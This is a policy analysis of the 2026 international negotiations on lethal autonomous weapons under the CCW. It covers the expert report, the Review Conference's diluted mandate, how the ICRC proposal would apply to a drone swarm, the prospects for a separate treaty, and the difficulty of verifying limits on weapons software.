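The CCW's group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on "elements of an instrument", a deliberately vague term that could mean a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Governments had not yet published the text when they announced it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN's disarmament office now lists the final report among the session's documents as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

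The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for the preparatory meeting. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that the law of war applies to them. It calls for control and human judgement, so that attacks comply with the law, and for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Its last section covers responsibility.

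The characterisation covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a category, as the chair confirmed before the group adopted the report. It excludes a weapon that attacks a group the planners have identified, such as a particular formation. Such a group is close to the American idea of a "specific target group", and it is equally unclear what happens once the formation scatters.

The passages on human control are looser. Italy's delegate described control as something people can exercise "directly or indirectly". Türkiye, where the maker of the Kargu-2 is based, stated its interpretation before the text was adopted. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye said the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant human control. It also said the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

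If other governments share that reading, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would count as an autonomous weapon. Its lack of a radio link would not by itself break the requirement of human control, because somebody had authorised the area and the target category. The strike might still be unlawful because of what the drone was sent to hit, under rules that predate the experts' meeting.

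Several governments regretted omissions. France cited the lack of legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system can change its own mission settings, standards for testing, and ways to put accountability into practice. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. The United States agreed that the group still had to settle when a modified weapon needs a new review. This is a large gap because companies keep retraining drone software.

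Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Under the December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS), nothing had consensus until everything did, so any government could easily reopen a settled paragraph in the final week.

### The November conference

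The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and had to decide what to do with this text. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower timetable, with a binding protocol by 2028.

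*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording shrank over the following days. Løvold supports a treaty, but he gives the successive versions in detail.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
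| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, the expert group now has two years to write an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. "Elaborate" and "negotiate" both mean drafting a text together, but under the adopted wording no government has promised to aim for a treaty, and each can object to one again in 2028.

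Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "concrete result", according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Human Rights Watch thought the conference had only postponed the problem. The praise is fair if the result is compared with the earlier mandate, under which the experts only formulated elements for a possible instrument. It is harder to justify given the UN secretary-general's target of a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

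Press accounts differ on who caused the collapse. The Guardian blames Russian objections. Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, while a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States. These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of the talks. According to Løvold, American and Russian diplomats both weakened the text during the week, but Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to decide.

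Russia and the United States had also given different reasons. Russia thinks existing law is enough. The United States had argued in September for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but it did not reject an instrument outright. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument, and India wanted the experts to continue deliberating, so more than the three countries in the headlines were resistant.

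Procedural disputes also took up much of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the conference had to cancel several formal meetings. Nakamitsu regretted that the conference never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing convention, at a time when more civilians were dying in wars.

### Would the Red Cross proposal stop a swarm?

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't adequately predict, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, it proposed that the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. It also called for limits on how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, and for a person to be able to supervise them and step in.

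Suppose an army sends ten drones to spend 20 minutes searching four square kilometres for enemy vehicles. The drones divide the targets among themselves, and each can attack once.

The ban on targeting people doesn't apply to these drones because they target vehicles, even though an attack would probably kill the crew. A soldier in a tank would therefore have less protection from autonomous weapons than one walking beside it. The ICRC can reply that a tank is always a military object, whereas a person may be a civilian, wounded or surrendering, which software can't reliably recognise. But the distinction needs a further rule for when the crew climbs out and runs. Otherwise, a drone could treat people close to the tank as part of its target.

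Whether the swarm is too unpredictable depends on how exact a prediction the treaty requires. Nobody could predict which drone will attack which tank, but the planners would know that the swarm will make at most ten attacks, all inside the area. A swarm that rewrote its own program in flight would be too unpredictable under any sensible test. For swarms that don't, governments would have to agree on what people must be able to predict. Engineers have no general method for working out a swarm's behaviour from its rules.

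The restrictions would do more. A target category of "vehicles" would be illegal because it includes farm trucks, so the army would have to narrow it to something like tanks. The same restriction would rule out a drone trained to attack propane tanks. The limit on scale would allow at most ten attacks. Where the weapon is used matters more, because software that rarely picks a wrong target at the front can be wrong most of the time in a town.

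Supervision is the hardest condition for armies to accept. Commanders want this kind of swarm because it can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, but without a link nobody can step in. A strict treaty would allow a supervised swarm to hunt tanks on empty ground but require it to break off the search if it lost contact. The proposal would change what armies do, which helps explain why some of them resist it. If negotiators weakened the supervision requirement to "where feasible", armies could always cite jamming as an excuse for not supervising a swarm.

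### A treaty outside the CCW

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, so the October vote was not final. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding, but the vote shows that a large majority of states wants talks.

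Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more definite. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft. Supporting negotiations doesn't commit a country to signing the result. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different forums and only 128 states belong to the CCW.

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon, through talks that no single country could block. After the CCW's 1996 rules on mines disappointed many governments, Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and they signed it in December 1997, a little over a year later. In 2006 CCW members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then started separate talks, and more than 100 states adopted a ban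 in 2008.

Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons can point to the results of earlier weapons bans. Members of the mine ban have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The ban on cluster munitions had some influence even in the United States, which has not joined it. The last American manufacturer stopped making these weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. A treaty can also give soldiers, engineers and investors a clear reason to refuse to use, build or fund the weapons it bans.

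Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can point to the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Five countries bordering Russia have left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel never joined the mine ban or the cluster munitions ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would not have bound the Russians who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone, and it would not bind the Americans planning for faster wars.

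South Africa's position suggests that those 163 votes may not all translate into support for talks outside the CCW. It wants a negotiating mandate, but in September it cautioned against moving the subject out of the CCW, where states with very different interests meet. Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a special conference on a new protocol. This would allow talks to start without Russia's agreement, though Russia could still insist that the conference adopt its results by consensus.

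A separate treaty seems more likely to set a standard than to change this war. Its supporters could also use the threat of one to get a better text from the CCW by 2028. The threat works only if enough countries with advanced drone industries are prepared to join. States that were never going to build such weapons give up nothing by banning them, so a treaty among them gives Moscow or Washington little reason to compromise.

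### Checking a rule about software

Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A drone that follows a marked truck and one that picks its own target may differ only in their software, and a soldier could load the forbidden version minutes after the inspector leaves.

Inspectors would learn more from the source code and the training images, but armies guard both because an enemy could use them to design decoys. Türkiye said in September that the experts' report should not be read as requiring states to share either. Even with full access, inspectors would need a way to confirm that the drones at the front were running the program they had examined.

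Hindustan Times points out that enforcement would probably depend on wreckage recovered after a strike, as in Zaporizhzhia. How well that works depends on the number of drones and on encryption. If investigators recover a usable computer from one drone in 20, and an army launches 100 forbidden drones, they have a more than 99 percent chance of recovering at least one computer. With ten drones, the chance is only about 40 percent. If encryption prevents investigators from reading nine in ten of the computers they recover, their chance of reading at least one from the 100 drones also falls to about 40 percent. Wreckage is therefore much more likely to expose a large campaign by an army with weak encryption than a few attacks by one with strong encryption.

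A treaty rule based on what a weapon can do, like the experts' characterisation, is easier to check than one based on how it was used. Investigators can test what a recovered drone is capable of, but they often can't establish who or what chose the target on its last flight. The disadvantage of a rule based on capability is that it would also cover a drone whose owners never switched on its ability to act alone.

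An even simpler treaty rule would require every armed drone to carry a working control link. Investigators could look for an antenna or a fibre-optic spool without reading any code, and the Zaporizhzhia drones would have failed that check immediately. But finding an antenna wouldn't prove that anybody was using it.

Governments could also try to restrict the supply of parts. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 governments, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42, coordinate export controls on military technology. According to Hindustan Times, neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Nvidia sells the computer found in the Russian drones to students and hobbyists from $249. It told the New York Times that it doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them. Controls strict enough to keep these computers from an army would also affect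 many harmless robots.

The remaining checks rely mostly on states reporting on themselves. The United States and India both favour voluntary exchanges about how states apply the rules. These could show whether an army tests each new version of its software, but only if the army is honest. The mine ban also relies largely on its members' own yearly reports, which outside campaigners check. Mines are easier to check than software, because anyone who digs one up can see from its fuse that a footstep sets it off.
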